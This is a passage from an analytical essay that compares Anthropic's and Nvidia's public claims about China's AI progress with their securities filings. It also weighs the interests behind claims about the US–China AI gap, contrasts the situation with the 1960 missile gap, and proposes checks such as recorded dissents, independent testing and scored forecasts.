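A company that misleads investors about something important can face lawsuits and penalties, so exaggerating in a securities filing is riskier than exaggerating in a speech. Filings therefore help show which claims a company is willing to stand behind. But companies also list almost anything that might go wrong, because shareholders find it harder to sue over a danger they were warned about. The government doesn't vouch for the contents either. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, states that no regulator has ruled on its accuracy. A gloomy risk factor is therefore weak evidence, and a claim that a company makes more boldly in a speech than in its filing is more revealing.

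#### Anthropic

Zhou picks out seven kinds of China-related disclosure in the filing. None of them is an estimate of how far behind Chinese developers are.

The difference is sharpest on distillation. In July Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra had in effect claimed that Chinese distillation had halved the American lead. In the filing, by Zhou's account, Anthropic says that third parties have tried to distill or copy its models and that this *could* erode its advantage and help competitors launch cheaper products. If the company's executives were confident that copying had already halved America's lead, shareholders would want to know. Lawyers may have preferred the vaguer wording because outsiders can't check the number, but that is also a reason for Congress to treat the number with caution.

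Anthropic also warns investors that stricter AI regulation in the West could let competitors in less regulated regions move faster. OpenAI used much the same argument against state laws, while Anthropic has asked the government for transparency rules and testing. Anthropic's warning is compatible with its request, since a company can support a rule and still expect some disadvantage from it. But if "less regulated" means China, the description is doubtful, because Chinese regulators check models before release.

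Anthropic has told the government that chip export controls protect the American lead. This is compatible with what it tells investors, which is that the controls have already affected how the world's chips are distributed and that further changes could alter the price of compute.

The audience seems to matter more when the subject is the danger of AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlights the company's warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) finds that the company mentions such risks only briefly and plays them down. Both can be right, since a startling phrase can be a small part of a very long document.

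Mowshowitz also points to a passage in Anthropic's filing that is relevant to Amodei's call for a slowdown. The company says that its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Amodei had called for a slowdown in September, before the filing, and the plan he set out in November would make developers wait before using a much stronger model to build better AI. Because that wait would delay work that Anthropic describes to investors as essential, the proposal runs against the company's interest and is more credible. However, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does, so the slowdown would not put it at a disadvantage to its American competitors.

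#### Nvidia

In its annual report for fiscal 2025, Nvidia warned that competitors' products might be cheaper or better than its own and could take market share. That risk factor refers to competitors listed earlier in the report and does not single out China or Huawei. Nvidia also said in its summary of risks that export restrictions may harm its business. Huang tells the public that the same restrictions harm the United States. Both may be true, but lost sales are direct evidence only of the harm to Nvidia.

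The company's financial statements are more useful for judging the size of its stake. In May 2026, the month Huang said that China had all the chips it needed, Nvidia forecast revenue of about $91 billion for the next quarter and assumed no sales of data center computing products in China. That assumption doesn't support his remark, because government restrictions are enough to explain it, but the forecast does show that Nvidia could grow very fast without China.

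Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s was about 2% of the year's revenue, which was $216 billion according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). The $27 billion a year that Nvidia might earn in an open Chinese market would have been about an eighth of that revenue. The Energy Mag also reports that the company lowered its top revenue goal for the year from $190 billion to $160 billion because of the H20 controls, then beat even the original goal and paid its leading executives maximum bonuses. Huang's personal stake in China lies mostly in Nvidia's share price. Nvidia would grow faster with the Chinese market but doesn't need it to survive, though Huang's stake was still large enough to bring him to Washington repeatedly.

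None of these comparisons shows a flat contradiction, so they don't establish deliberate distortion by either company. They also don't show that the speeches were true, since someone who is sincerely mistaken will tell investors and Congress the same thing.

### The claimants compared

The table lists one prominent claim from each group and splits the policy advocates by their view of export controls. Each verdict applies only to the claim listed.

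| Group | Stake | Direction the stake predicts | Claim | Measured lag at the time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sellers | Sales in China | Calm about smuggling, alarm about rules that limit sales | Huang, November 2025: China "is going to win" | 6.7 months | Moved with the stake; too vague to test |
| Frontier developers | Weaker rivals, confident investors | A wide lead for customers, a threatened one for Congress | Anthropic, July 2026: the lead is 6 to 9 months and could have been 12 to 18 | About 3 months (Kimi K3) | High for the lead; unsupported for the effect of distillation |
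| Congressional commission | Attention and standing | Alarm | Helberg, November 2024: China is racing towards AGI | 9.8 months (DeepSeek V3, a month later) | True of some companies, unproven for the government |
| Defense bodies and officials | Budgets, and the president's approval | Alarm for budgets; calm while the president sought better relations | Pentagon, December 2025: China narrowed the gap in 2024 | 6.7 months (November 2025) | Plausible, but vague and a year old |
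| Supporters of controls | Reputation and funding | Either: a wide gap shows success, a narrow one shows need | Feith, June 2026: compute will decide, and China is far behind | 3.4 months for models (GLM-5.2) | Right about chips, unproven about what they decide |
| Critics of controls | Reputation, clients and funding | A narrow gap, as proof of failure | The Cipher Brief, April 2026: the lead is 2 or 3 months despite the controls | 2.2 to 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | Possible, but no proof that the controls failed |

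The commission's interest favours only alarm, and the interest of critics of the controls favours only claims of a narrow gap. In the other four rows, the claimant's interest fits more than one account of the gap, so it is often a poor guide to what a claimant will say about China's progress. It is a much better guide to the policy attached to the claim. Huang, for example, described the gap in at least three ways but kept asking for roughly the same policy.

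### How this differs from the missile gap

In 1960, alarm about Soviet missiles supported one policy, building more American ones. A reader of the secret estimates could have seen that the Air Force's figures were the highest and discounted them. Alarm about Chinese AI supports both selling chips to China, so that Huawei does not take over the market, and refusing to sell them, so that Chinese developers do not catch up. Discounting every alarming figure would therefore not correct for bias, and would sometimes add to it.

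Opposing interests help correct for bias when the two sides dispute the same fact in public, as they did with smuggling. They help much less when an assumption suits both sides. Huang and Amodei want opposite rules, but both tell Washington that the outcome of a contest with China depends on getting those rules right. The armed services also competed with each other in 1960, yet all their estimates were too high.

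Some of the shared error may come from ordinary psychology. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites work by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon on biases that favor hawkish choices. One is a tendency to attribute a rival's hostile acts to its character and overlook how far they are responses to one's own actions. The CIA's analysts made that mistake about Soviet programs. But some errors about Chinese AI have gone the other way, as when experts in 2022 overestimated America's lead by putting it at three years or more.

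Writing in 2004 about the case for invading Iraq, the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann proposed signs of threat inflation that can be checked without knowing anyone's motive. The signs are claims beyond what disinterested experts find plausible, worst-case answers to several unrelated questions, double standards for evidence, and circular arguments. The Air Force fits this description well, since it assumed the worst about Soviet aims, secrecy and missile performance and treated missing evidence as a reason for a higher count. Among claims about AI, Alexandr Wang's statement that China was spending three times as much as the United States is beyond the plausible range, unless he meant only government spending. Michael Kuiken's defense of the AGI program is nearly circular, because a failure to find a Chinese program would not have changed his advice. The Pentagon's description of Chinese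 military AI as modest shows none of these signs.

Today's public is also better able to check some claims. It took satellites to settle the missile question, and the results were secret. Anyone with enough computing power can test a new Chinese open-weight model within days of its release.

### Procedures that reduce the problem

Recorded dissents preserve a minority's reasons until better evidence arrives. The Army's dissent on Soviet missiles in August 1960 came closer to the truth than the majority view, but it did not persuade the other agencies, and the public never saw it. In 2002, the State Department's intelligence bureau correctly doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program, but the published version of the intelligence estimate left out its dissent. Dissents help most when they reach the people who have to judge the claim. The intelligence agencies could publish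 their dissents on Chinese AI, along with an estimated range for how far China lags.

Disclosure of interests is the most popular remedy, but its record is mixed. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested it in 2005 by having people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had a better view. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was too high exaggerated more if they knew their incentive had been disclosed, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosure also depends on compliance, which has been poor among think-tank witnesses in the House. Disclosure can't replace a second opinion, but it is still worth having because it helps readers see where to look for one.

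Testers who are independent of the claimants provide a better check. CAISI, which had picked its tests in advance, found DeepSeek V4 much further behind than DeepSeek's own choice of tests suggested. Independent testers lack the claimant's motive to skew results, but they can still make mistakes, and outside estimates for that model also differed widely. Several testers with different funders, using some unpublished questions, are therefore better than one official tester. Outside testers can measure released models, but not a government's intentions or a company's secret models.

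Forecasts can be scored as well. A common method, the Brier score, takes the probability *p* that someone gave to an event and compares it with the result *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

> score = (*p* − *o*)²

The Brier score for a forecast is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Lin Junyang of Alibaba said in January 2026 that there was at most a 20% chance of the world's leading AI company being Chinese within five years. If he meant 20%, his forecast will score 0.04 if no Chinese company leads by then and 0.64 if one does. Huang's forecast that China will win is too vague to score.

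Scoring forecasts seems to work, at least over short periods. In a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that brief training and teamwork made volunteers' forecasts more accurate, and that the best forecasters mostly stayed good from one year to the next. Most questions had answers within about a year, so the results are less informative about AGI forecasts. Scoring also can't test claims about what would have happened under a different policy.

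Few people who make these claims will volunteer a precise forecast, since a vague one can't embarrass them. A congressional committee that hears China is about to overtake the United States in AI could ask the witness which measure will show it, by what date and with what probability, and read the answer back at the next hearing.
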